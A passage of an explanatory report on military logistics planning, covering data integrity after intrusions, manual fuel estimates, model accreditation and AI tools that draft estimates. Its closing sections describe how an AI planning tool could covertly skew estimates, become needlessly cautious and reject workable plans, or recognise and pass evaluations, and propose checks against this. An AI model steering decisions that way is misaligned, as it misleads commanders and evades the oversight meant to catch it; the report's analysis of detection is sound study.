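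Signatures also help after a force discovers an intrusion. The Senate Armed Services Committee quotes a 2013 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that commanders under cyberattack "may rapidly lose trust" in their information and find it hard to regain. A staff that finds three false records may start to doubt thousands of others and reject plans it could support. Valid signatures would let the staff keep using the records that nobody had changed.

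### Offline copies

Maersk's surviving copy in Ghana shows the value of keeping data where an intruder cannot reach it. Secret changes to records are harder to undo than a shutdown because backups also copy the false entries. If a depot keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a change after 60, every backup contains the false entry. A force therefore needs to keep some older backups and compare them with current records to find changes that no repair, delivery or issue of supplies explains.

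Even a clean copy may be badly out of date. If an intruder entered a system in early 2026 and the owner noticed in November, the last copy that was certainly clean would be about ten months old. To get current stock figures from it, staff would have to add every delivery and subtract every issue since it was made, using signed entries or paper receipts. Otherwise, they would have to count the stock again.

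## Loss of manual planning skill

A staff that has recounted its fuel after an intrusion still has to work out how long the fuel will last. If its planning software is down, officers must calculate this by hand using a table of planning factors. The skill is also useful when the software works, because an officer who knows roughly what the answer should be can spot one that is badly wrong.

US Army trainers have complained for years that staffs estimate poorly. They have good evidence of this, but much less that software caused it.

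### A brigade's fuel, worked by hand

The estimate starts with the vehicles. In a 2016 U.S. Army article, Johnson and Coryell, then trainers at the National Training Center, take a company with 14 Bradleys. Each burns 1.4 gallons an hour while idling and 18 on rugged ground. If they idle for 16 hours and move for eight, the company needs

14 × 1.4 × 16 + 14 × 18 × 8 ≈ 2,330 gallons (8,800 litres)

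Moving for 12 hours instead of eight would raise this to about 3,260. The planner repeats the calculation for every type of vehicle and adds the results. An armoured brigade on the attack burns up to 56,255 gallons every 12 to 24 hours, according to another U.S. Army article, by Lieutenant Colonel Mike Hammond, a senior trainer at the same centre. His figures for the brigade's fuel trucks and tanks imply about 2,500 gallons a load, so a brigade that burns 56,255 gallons a day needs 23 loads.

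The planner then works out how long each trip takes. The U.S. Army's *Transportation Reference Data* (1997) gives the formula:

turnaround time = 2 × distance / speed + delays

The manual suggests a speed of 16 km/h on bad roads, 2.5 hours for loading and unloading, and a 20-hour working day. In its practice exercise, 84.7 percent of trucks are available. Suppose the brigade uses 24 of its 48 fuel trucks to carry fuel forward from a supply point, so that about 20 are working. Each day they can deliver

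20 trucks × 2,500 gallons × 20 hours / turnaround time

The table assumes that the brigade advances 40 kilometres a day on bad roads, the supply point stays where it is, and the brigade starts with 50,000 gallons in reserve.

| Day | Distance (km) | Round trip (hours) | Possible delivery (gallons) | Reserve left (gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.5 | 133,300 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 12.5 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
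| 3 | 120 | 17.5 | 57,100 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 160 | 22.5 | 44,400 | 38,200 |
| 5 | 200 | 27.5 | 36,400 | 18,300 |
| 6 | 240 | 32.5 | 30,800 | None (7,200 short) |

Deliveries fall below consumption on the fourth day, and the brigade runs out of fuel on the sixth. On good roads, where the manual's speed is 32 km/h, the fuel would last until the tenth. But if the brigade burned 56,255 gallons every 12 hours, it would run out on the third day. The planner can see that the fuel rate matters more than anything else in the calculation, and that moving the supply point forward by the third day would keep the advance going.

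### Recognising an absurd answer

Suppose the planning software treats the brigade's daily requirement of 56,255 gallons as litres, converts it to gallons, and reports a need for only 14,900 gallons, or six truckloads. An officer who has done the calculation a few times will remember that an attacking armoured brigade needs more than 20 truckloads and will look for the mistake, but one who has only ever typed in the unit's name and read the result has no reason to question it.

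People lose this sense of scale without practice, and software makes it easy to stop practising. Johnson and Coryell reported that many brigades at the National Training Center sent automated requests without any analysis and relied on routine deliveries from higher headquarters. In fiscal 2015, units there hauled 59,800 gallons of water back and forth unnecessarily. Shorter courses would also leave less time for practice, but little public information exists on how many hours Army logistics courses devote to hand estimates, or whether that number has fallen.

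Printed tables also go out of date. The 1997 transport manual lists the M151, a successor to the jeep, but has no data for the fuel-carrying version of a medium truck that was then new. An older U.S. Army manual warns that even its current supply rates are only for "very broad planning". An officer who falls back on an old table may get the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

### What Army trainers have seen

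The most recent direct evidence comes from trainers at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center, the Army's training centre at Hohenfels in Germany. *Winning with Sustainment* (Fuller, 2025) summarises what they saw in exercises from 2022 to 2024. The staffs of brigade support battalions, which supply a brigade's other units, often tracked the battle only on digital systems. They kept vital information in spreadsheets, shared drives, phones and tablets. In some brigades, two staff sections had different versions of the supply situation. Some units had attractive software charts, but the brigade commander still often asked for a traditional summary.

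Fuller does not count how many staffs had these problems or test whether officers could do an estimate by hand. The trainers mainly want units to keep paper charts as a backup. These would preserve the stock figures if the computers failed, but someone would still have to do the calculations by hand.

Hammond writes that support battalions struggle because they underestimate time and distance and do not analyse consumption precisely enough. He says they prefer to have units come to a central supply point, which takes little planning, even when the front is too far away for that to work. He attributes this habit to the large fixed bases of Iraq and Afghanistan. Newton (2025), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, also blames those wars for what he calls a "near total loss in critical fieldcraft skills Army-wide". If they are right, planners would have lost practice even without better software, and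 switching the software off in exercises would solve only part of the problem.

Staffs may have to work without their usual systems even if nobody has hacked the network. The tools battalions use to plan supply convoys need electricity and emit signals that an enemy can target (Small Wars Journal, 2025). In National Training Center exercise 24-04, which had limited communications, a brigade put its supply, personnel and medical planners together at the main command post, according to the U.S. Army's *Logistics Evolution at the National Training Center*. This let them compare figures without a network, though one strike might have killed them all.

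The 1st Armored Division's simulated war also shows why people need to check software even when it is working. The division's supply units averaged 11 missions a day, and the plan seemed to succeed. Coaches asked whether that number was reasonable. Tarlton and Cardenas acknowledge that in a real fight it would have pushed crews to their limits, and there were too few troops to protect the convoys. The staff cut the number to four. Someone had to consider driver fatigue to find this problem, but did not have to recalculate the whole plan.

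These accounts establish that many staffs now plan poorly, but not how much worse staffs have become, because there appears to be no public record of how well earlier staffs did the same task.

### Indirect evidence from medicine, flying and navigation

The best-known recent study of skill loss concerns doctors, so it is only indirect evidence about planners. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 to help find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

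Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why this does not prove that AI made the doctors worse. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not rule out others. They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, and they could not analyse the 19 doctors individually because each did too few examinations.

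A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The change in their odds of finding one could plausibly have been anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. This range excludes a fall as large as the 31 percent in the Polish study, but not a smaller one, and the two studies counted different growths. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain, because some did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed.

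An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another colonoscopy study as reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI and concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The review also covers experiments in which people reading medical scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That finding may matter more to a logistics staff, which will use its software most days and needs to notice when the software fails.

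Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they could still handle the aircraft well with little recent practice, but had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If planners are similar, they will lose the habit of checking whether a result makes sense long before they forget how to calculate it.

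The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The decision shows that the Navy thought a backup was worth some teaching time, but not how much skill its officers had lost.

### The case against hand methods

Estimates made by hand are slow, and may be too out of date to use by the time the staff has briefed them. McLachlan writes in *Data-Centric Command and Control* that "commanders maneuver in hours while logisticians plan in days".

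Manual fuel calculations are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a brigade has 40 types of vehicle and the staff uses three fuel rates for each: idling, on roads and across country. One day's estimate takes 120 multiplications. If a tired officer has a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong, there is only about a 30 percent chance that all are right.

Even published examples contain mistakes. Hammond gives the brigade's fuel capacity as 240,000 gallons in one place and 270,000 in another. He also writes that the support battalion must distribute 62 percent of the larger figure to keep up with consumption of 56,255 gallons, but 56,255 is only 21 percent of 270,000. The 1997 manual's general formula for daily deliveries appears to leave out turnaround time, which its formula for short hauls includes. For the brigade above, the general formula would give an answer of about one truck, whether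 the front was 10 kilometres away or 200.

Simple methods also leave things out. The fuel example ignores traffic jams, enemy attacks and the fuel the trucks burn, so it is probably too optimistic, like the simplest spreadsheet in Gill's comparison of airlift models.

Training time is scarce as well. The exercises Fuller describes also revealed badly built fighting positions, manned by soldiers who often did not know their weapons well. A support battalion that cannot defend itself needs to practise defence more urgently than manual calculation.

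These are strong arguments against training every staff to replace its software. To do so, a staff needs up-to-date tables, a full list of vehicles, forms it has practised using for each class of supply, and a way to collect reports without a network. A brigade that may have to turn off its radios needs some of this, as does an F-35 squadron that may have to operate disconnected from its logistics system. Manual planning would be hopeless for a national depot with hundreds of thousands of different parts.

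Checking the software takes much less skill than planning by hand. An officer needs to remember a few figures, such as how many truckloads the brigade uses in a day and how far a truck can go and return, convert units reliably, and know whether the answer should rise or fall when an input changes. If the distance doubles and the program still gives the same number of trucks, something is wrong. Calculating the brigade's fuel by hand takes about ten minutes and would expose both the confusion of litres with gallons and the faulty formula. It would not catch a 10 percent error, but few commanders would choose a different plan because of one.

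### Current training and backup tools

Fuller recommends that units practise with paper charts at their home bases and plan supply in the field, not from an office, during brigade exercises. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the 16th Sustainment Brigade, which supports US forces in Europe, has introduced a recurring certification for junior leaders and more training in supply under drone and missile attack. The brigade is also trying out AI for transport planning.

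Senior leaders are putting more emphasis on software. In Army Sustainment's *Army Maintenance Modernization* (2026), Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue, the Army's chief logistics staff officer, warns that the Army can no longer count on secure communications. She also sets out a maintenance system built on predictive analysis, AI and remote advice from experts. Her plan is consistent with her warning only if units can still work when the connection fails.

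One backup for brigades is the Logistics Estimation Workbook, which calculates supplies, maintenance, transport and casualties. Its planning factors mirror those of the Army's Planning Data Branch, which also supplies factors to the main planning program (Green, *The Logistics Estimation Workbook*, 2016). Brigades can therefore use the workbook if that program stops working, but they cannot use it to detect errors in the shared factors.

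This training has few measured results. The 1st Armored Division extended its supply planning from 48–72 hours ahead to 120 hours, but it did so by reorganising meetings and improving its estimates, and a longer forecast is not necessarily more accurate. The National Training Center could publish how much water and fuel units haul back unused, as Johnson and Coryell did for water in 2015. It would also have to record shortages, since a brigade can avoid hauling water back by ordering too little.

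The Army could also directly test how well staffs check software estimates. Instructors would give each staff 20 estimates, five of them with a planted error such as a wrong unit or a missing battalion. They would then count how many errors the staff caught and how many sound estimates it rejected. If half of the staffs, chosen at random, first spent a day practicing estimation by hand, the difference in scores would show whether the practice helped.

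## Checking whether the models are right

An officer who can spot an absurd answer still can't tell whether a plausible one is right. That requires comparing the model with the real world, preferably before anyone relies on the result. The Pentagon's formal procedure for this is verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A).

### From intended use to sign-off

The Department of Defense's current policy is Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification checks that a program matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation checks how accurately the model and its data represent the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an official certification that the model is acceptable for that purpose. If the design of a fuel program leaves out the fuel burned by idling engines, the program can pass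 verification because it matches the design, but it should fail validation.

The work starts with a statement of intended use, covering the kind of problem, how the user will run the model and what output it will give. The statement should be specific enough to test, such as "estimating to within two days when a brigade would reach a European port by sea" rather than "estimating deployment times". The organisation then sets acceptance criteria, runs its tests, and records the results with their limitations and risks. The record must identify the version of the model and the sources and dates of its data. Finally, an accreditation authority, named in the record, decides whether to approve the use. The templates in MIL-STD-3022, a military standard, include an accreditation plan and a verification and validation report, according to AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*.

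The instruction defines a model broadly enough to include a brigade's fuel spreadsheet, but it lets organisations match how thoroughly they check a model to the risk of the decision it supports. Each service has the final say on whether models represent its own forces accurately. The Army, for example, knows its trucks better than anyone, but it also has an interest in how capable they look.

Stricter rules apply to models that stand in for live data in operational tests. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to quantify the uncertainty in the results, a step the general instruction treats as supplementary. It also forbids them to validate a model with the data used to build or train it. Where live data are missing, testers can vary the inputs, compare the model with a more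 detailed one or ask experts, but the lack of live data may still rule out accreditation. These rules don't cover a deployment model used only for planning.

### Why approval for one use does not carry over

Suppose an airlift model always gives arrival dates three days too early. It estimates that one fleet would take 12 days to move a brigade and another 16, when the true figures are 15 and 19. Because the error is the same for both, the estimates still show correctly which fleet is faster and that the difference is four days. An official could reasonably accredit the model for deciding which aircraft to buy.

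A planner then uses the same model to test a plan with a 14-day deadline. The model shows the first fleet meeting the deadline, when it would actually arrive a day late. This error was harmless in the model's first use, but here it changes the result.

### Plans that nobody tries

Validation needs real outcomes, and a feasibility test limits which outcomes anyone will see.

| Estimate and decision | The force could support the operation | The force could not support it |
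|---|---|---|
| Feasible, and the commander tries it | Seen: supplies last | Seen: shortages expose a false assurance |
| Feasible, but the commander chooses another plan | Not seen | Not seen |
| Infeasible, and the staff drops it | Not seen: a false limit | Not seen: a correct rejection |

Suppose a model assesses 100 plans and passes 60, and commanders try all 60. Six run out of supplies. Ten of the 40 rejected plans would have worked, but nobody knows that. The staff sees 54 successes in 60 attempts, or 90 percent, while the model was correct on 84 of the 100 plans.

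The staff responds to the six failures by adding a safety margin. The model now passes 50 plans, of which two fail, so the visible success rate rises to 96 percent. But false limits have increased from 10 to 16, and the model is right about only 82 plans. A commander might accept that trade, since four fewer failed operations could be worth six lost opportunities, but nobody can judge it unless the record includes the false limits as well as the failures.

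Commanders sometimes test a pessimistic estimate by going ahead despite it, as Eisenhower did at the Seine in 1944. An overly optimistic estimate can also go unnoticed when soldiers improvise their way out of a shortage.

### The F-35 combat simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment is a simulator in which pilots fly F-35 missions against modern threats that are not available on open-air test ranges. The Pentagon needed it to finish the aircraft's initial operational testing, which began in 2018. The last open-air trial took place in June 2021, but the simulator was not ready for its 64 trials until September 2023. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says the "extended delay" in completing verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) also held up preparations to test the next generation of F-35 software.

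The program's executive committee accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, including some in its models of the aircraft and of enemy and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the measures for handling them and judged that the testing would be adequate. The program then ran all the trials within the month.

The Pentagon kept buying aircraft during the delay. By the end of that September, manufacturers had produced 628 for the US services, though the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024. The Pentagon therefore took on much of the risk that the tests were supposed to reduce.

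Accreditation also has to be repeated as the aircraft changes. Version 30R08 of the aircraft's software first flew in December 2021. DOT&E later reported that the program planned to accredit the matching simulator model in early fiscal 2027, about five years after that flight.

### Deployment models and long use

The best public evidence on checks of logistics models is about 20 years old. In 2004 the Pentagon began a study of whether it had enough ships, aircraft and other transport for its wars. The study used nine models, including AMP, the movement simulator described earlier. According to GAO's *Defense Transportation* (2005), eight of the nine had not gone through the verification, validation and accreditation that policy required.

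Officials replied that the models had proved reliable over many years, and that experts worked with the output daily and corrected errors, which amounted to an equivalent process. Experts who use the models daily can compare estimates with the movements that take place, but they learn little about the movements that a model ruled out. A model that is too cautious would therefore probably go two decades without complaints, just as an accurate one would.

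GAO could not assess the equivalent process because the Pentagon had little documentation of it. The department promised to describe the process in the study. The following year, GAO's *Defense Transportation* (2006) found a description but no other records to support it. Officials also could not provide documents showing how senior leaders had reached key decisions.

The study concluded that planned transport was adequate, with acceptable risk, at a time when the Pentagon intended to spend more than $50 billion on transport over six years. Its report mentioned the need for better models or data more than 80 times. The study also assumed heavy use of a process for sending units early, although it lacked the data to model that process. In one scenario, the process accounted for about 60 percent of the airlift before combat. If early deployment went less smoothly than assumed, the finding that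 transport was adequate could have been wrong.

The Pentagon said GAO's review contained errors, which GAO denied, but the Pentagon agreed to use properly accredited models for critical missions in future studies. There is little public evidence on whether the current versions of AMP and JFAST, or the readiness tools in Army Vantage, are accredited for the ways planners use them. The inspector general's audits of Marine squadrons and sealift ships, described earlier, examined how accurate readiness reports were and how they were checked. They did not test whether a good rating predicts that a unit will perform well.

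### Testing against past operations

Analysts can back-test a model by giving it only the data that planners had before a past deployment, then comparing its estimate with what happened. They can run it again with corrected data to see how much of the error came from the inputs. Suppose the model estimated 20 days and the force took 26. If the model estimates 24 days when given the ships that actually sailed and the dates they left, wrong inputs caused four days of the error and the model caused the other two.

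Large deployments are rare, so a model's good record may be luck. If deployments planned with a model arrive on time only 70 percent of the time, there is still a 17 percent chance that five in a row will. Records can also be misleading. DOT&E warns that the F-35's reliability figures look better than they should because many jets fly with failed parts awaiting replacement, and those parts cannot fail again until they are replaced.

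Past deployments also leave out the plans that staffs rejected, but exercises can test some of them. If staffs tried 8 of the 40 rejected plans in the example, chosen at random, they would have a 92 percent chance of trying at least one of the ten that would work. Where a whole plan is too expensive or dangerous to try, a unit can test the part that made it fail in the model. The Department of Defense manual allows testers to break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. If a plan fails because a mountain road supposedly carries only 500 tons a day, a unit could check that figure by running convoys for a few days, without carrying out the attack.

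### Varying assumptions and comparing models

An analyst can also change one assumption at a time until the answer changes. In the earlier airlift example with four parking places, the plan misses its 15-day deadline once each aircraft spends more than about 4 hours 19 minutes on the ground. That limit is more useful to the commander than "feasible", because someone can check it by timing a crew unloading an aircraft. This method misses cases where several assumptions go wrong together, so the analyst should also try combinations that an enemy attack could cause.

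Comparing models helps when there is no real outcome to check them against. Gill's four models of the Stryker deployment, for example, gave different answers about whether the brigade could arrive in time. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they may all use the same wrong planning factor.

### What one more escort-hour is worth

Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed rates. It also gives a shadow price for each limit, the amount the result would improve if that limit were relaxed by one unit.

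Suppose a supply base sends out trucks carrying 10 tons each on two roads. A trip on the northern road takes 8 truck-hours and 2 hours of an escort vehicle's time. The southern road is longer but safer, so a trip takes 12 truck-hours and 1 escort-hour. The base has 960 truck-hours and 160 escort-hours a day. If x is the number of northern trips and y the number of southern trips, the planner wants to

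maximise 10x + 10y

subject to 8x + 12y ≤ 960 and 2x + y ≤ 160, with neither x nor y below zero.

The best answer is 60 northern trips and 40 southern ones, which reach both limits and deliver 1,000 tons. The operation needs 1,050 tons, so a simple feasibility test would reject it.

To find the shadow prices, call the value of a truck-hour u and that of an escort-hour v. The hours a trip uses must be worth the 10 tons it delivers:

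8u + 2v = 10 and 12u + v = 10

These give u = 0.625 and v = 2.5, so one more truck-hour would add 0.625 tons a day and one more escort-hour would add 2.5. Delivering the missing 50 tons would take either 80 more truck-hours or 20 more escort-hours. If headquarters is holding 40 escort-hours in reserve, the staff can ask the commander to release half of them instead of reporting that the operation is impossible.

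Shadow prices also help a staff decide which input to check. An escort-hour is worth four times as much as a truck-hour, but the base has six times as many truck-hours. If the staff has underestimated truck-hours by 96, a tenth of its figure, the true capacity is 1,060 tons and the plan works. If it has instead underestimated escort-hours by the same percentage, the true capacity is only 1,040 tons.

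A shadow price holds only over a certain range. Once the base has 240 escort-hours, all of its trucks will be using the northern road, and another escort would add nothing. Shadow prices are also only approximate when a plan must use whole numbers of ships or trucks.

### Closed code, secrecy and models that change

A company that owns a model can make it hard to check. DOT&E reported that licensing problems with the software model of the F-35 had contributed to delays in modernising the simulator. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers are to work with program managers on contracts that guarantee the government access to the models used in operational tests, the models' results and the companies' experts. The government can negotiate this access more easily before it signs a contract than after, as the F-35 program's trouble in getting technical data suggests. Without the code,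 a staff can still run a model on cases with known answers, but it may not be able to find out why the model gets one wrong.

Secrecy limits who can check the models. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has archived copies. The reports included the one on the F-35 that disclosed the unrecorded resets. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a real danger, but the reports were unclassified, and a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argues that the law requires a public version. Withholding new details of weaknesses would be easier to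 justify than hiding reports that foreign governments have had years to copy.

Predictive maintenance models raise another difficulty because their owners may retrain them as data arrive. Accreditation applies to a specific version, so if a model is retrained every week, the version under review would be 13 versions out of date by the end of a three-month review. A service could instead accredit a procedure that requires each new version to pass a fixed set of test cases, kept out of its training data, before anyone uses it. Someone would have to replace those cases occasionally, or the developers would gradually tune the model to them.

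### Cuts to the test office and the case for speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that sets the rules for validating models in operational tests. The order reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within a week (Military Times, 2026). The office had 82 civilians at the time (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025), so it lost fewer people than posts.

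GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because testing had finished or the program had ended. GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a faulty system that had reached troops as a result.

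The cuts probably matter more for weapons and their support software than for deployment models, which DOT&E does not normally test. In August 2023, DOT&E approved a test of F-35 squadrons working with their ALIS server disconnected, but it ordered more tests because the plan covered only one way of losing the connection. An official overseeing too many programs could easily miss such a gap.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by saying that the office's redundant work was slowing delivery of the best systems to troops. Hegseth made the broader case that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

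The argument for rushing has some force for planning software, because staffs keep using the old program while they wait for the new one. Suppose the old program gets 20 estimates in 100 wrong and the new one should get 10 wrong. During a year of checking, staffs would then make 10 avoidable errors for every 100 estimates. But if there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden fault makes the new program wrong 60 times in 100, its expected number of errors per 100 estimates is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, the same as the old program's, so rushing has no advantage.

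Programs can also start testing earlier instead of skipping it. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a program and test in repeated rounds, using digital copies of the system. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. A staff could test new planning software by running it beside the old software for a few months and investigating every plan on which their results differ. Plans that only the old software rejects deserve particular attention, since some of those rejections may come from false limits that nobody had a reason to question.

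## AI systems that write the estimate

Two planning programs are easy to compare when both take the same inputs. A language model, an AI program trained on large amounts of text, can also choose the inputs. Given a draft plan, it can pick the planning factors, calculate the estimate or pass the calculation to other software, and write the explanation that the commander reads. Because it may pick different factors each time, two of its estimates can differ widely even when the arithmetic in both is correct.

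### Tools in use and on trial in 2026

The US military already uses general-purpose language models every day. The Army began prototyping one, CamoGPT, in 2024, and thousands of people use it daily, according to DefenseScoop (2026). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, has since added a tool for building agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out several steps of a task. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promotes the tool to all three million staff for work "from logistics to strategy", with no coding needed. Staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Many were probably experiments, since the agents had run about 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 each.

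Soldiers also build AI tools on Army Vantage. *Soldiers don't wait for AI. They build it* (Sulzona and Daker, 2026) describes an April 2026 contest in which 42 teams had 48 hours to build one. First place went to a dashboard for managing helicopter overhauls at the Corpus Christi depot, and second to one that combines ammunition, training and readiness data to make forecasts. The winning tools are live on the platform. Judges awarded up to 30 points for value to the mission, 25 for technical depth, 25 for innovation, 15 for execution and 5 for collaboration between people and AI. No category was specifically for accuracy, though the judges questioned each team after a live demonstration.

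Products that come closer to writing a whole logistics estimate are still on trial. In June 2026, III Armored Corps, which commands several divisions, signed an 18-month contract to use Navigator, from the start-up Gallatin AI. Navigator forecasts consumption of every class of supply and helps planners draft courses of action, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026), which relies largely on the company's own description. The 1st Cavalry Division is trying a rival, Rune Technologies' TyrOS, which forecasts shortages and generates resupply options (The Defense Post's *US Army Awards Rune $2M for AI Logistics in Contested Environments*). The Army has since given Rune a $99 million contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards $99 million contract for AI-enabled TyrOS logistics platform*).

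COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, is more experimental. Its designers want to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The agents that the Defense Logistics Agency has put into service work in customer service and IT (GovCIO Media & Research's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*) and do not decide whether an operation is feasible.

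### Few scores, and old ones

Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division has been putting AI into all its staff sections. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports his conclusion that language models do not understand three-dimensional space and are "not good for developing course of action". His objection matters less for a fuel estimate than for an air assault, and it is one commander's judgement, with no test score to support it.

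Researchers have published AI models' scores on simpler civilian planning problems. In early 2024, the TravelPlanner test asked models to plan trips within a budget and other limits, and GPT-4 met every limit in 0.6 percent of cases. Later that year, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on block-stacking puzzles. It solved 97.8 percent of 600 solvable problems, but of 100 problems with no solution, it recognised only 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan that could not work for 54. In a logistics estimate, the same error would present an impossible operation as feasible.

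Both tests used models that are far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current tools. The second test's design is still worth copying, because it measures how often a model accepts an impossible task as well as how often it solves a possible one. A test for logistics should also count the workable plans a model rejects.

### Choosing the assumptions

Suppose a plan needs 1,900 tons of supplies a day, and a staff has 120 ten-ton trucks and a choice of two roads. Experience suggests that 80 to 90 percent of the trucks will work and that crews can drive 18 to 20 hours a day. A round trip takes 9 to 10 hours on the coast road and 10 to 11 on the inland road. The daily delivery is

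120 × share working × 10 tons × hours driven / hours per round trip

| Assumptions | Coast road (tons a day) | Inland road (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of every range | 2,040 (passes) | 1,846 (fails) |
| Cautious for the coast, generous for inland | 1,728 (fails) | 2,160 (passes) |

The second row reverses the result using only figures that an experienced officer might accept. A conventional program could give the same answer, but a person would have to enter those figures. A language model can choose them itself and give a reason, for example that salt air will put more trucks out of action on the coast. The reason may be sound, but it may have had no influence on the figure, because a model can write a plausible explanation for a figure it reached in some other way.

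SHAEF's Berlin study at least gave the date by which SHAEF needed Antwerp. If a model writes "the port will support the advance" without a date, the commander has no specific claim about timing to dispute.

### The misalignment argument

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Applied to logistics, the argument for worrying about this has five steps:

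1. Commanders choose mostly from the options their staffs brief to them.
2. A tool that drafts the estimates affects which options those are, because it sets margins, describes risks and determines which alternatives the staff works out at all.
3. Small changes, each of them defensible, can push an option over or under the threshold.
4. Nobody tries the rejected options, so a needless rejection goes unnoticed.
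5. A tool with an aim of its own could therefore steer decisions for a long time without any authority to command.

These steps show that such steering is possible, but it would do much harm only if four conditions held. Many staffs would have to rely on the tool, and their checks on it would have to be weak. The tool's bias would have to favour the same kinds of option consistently. The tool would also need an aim that the bias served, such as preventing attacks that its training had made it averse to.

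The fourth condition is the most speculative, but a tool could do similar damage without it. If developers reward a model whenever its plans avoid shortages, and never penalise it for missed opportunities, it will learn to be too cautious. Commanders would lose the same options, even though the model had no aim beyond the one its developers carelessly gave it.

Other causes can also produce a skewed estimate, and each calls for a different check.

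| Cause | Likely pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Mistakes in both directions, or all from one bad record | Count the stock and redo the sum |
| Vendor interest | Options that need the vendor's products look better | Have someone with no stake in the contract redo the estimate |
| Policy set by people | The same margin in every estimate | Find the written rule and who approved it |
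| Misaligned aim | Bias that depends on what the operation is for | Change the purpose and keep the logistics the same |

For the last check, a staff could request two estimates for the same trucks, road, load and threat, with one labelled an attack and the other flood relief. The tonnage should be identical. A difference would show that the purpose had affected the estimate, but not whether the cause was a hidden policy or a habit the model learned from its training text. The test could also miss a misaligned model that recognised it as a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

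### Reasons for doubt

Someone who walks into the depot can find 300 tons of ammunition that a tool left out of its estimate. Physical counts limit how wrong any estimate can be, although they cannot establish how long a convoy will take under fire.

Rival staffs are another obstacle to a tool steering the commander's choice. A brigade's estimate goes to a division and often to a corps, and officers who want the rejected option will argue for it, as Montgomery and Patton did. This protection weakens if every headquarters uses the same tool. The tool would also have to recognise which option each figure affected, across thousands of separate sessions. But copies of one model would not need to coordinate, because a bias learned in training would be present in all of them.

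No military is publicly known to have found an AI system deliberately skewing its logistics estimates. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most of the tools are still being tested and few staffs keep records that would expose it. But the Army's maintenance data are so poor that a bad entry is by far the most likely explanation for a strange estimate today, and an officer who started by suspecting deliberate skewing would usually waste time.

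### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to limits on what the models could do, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

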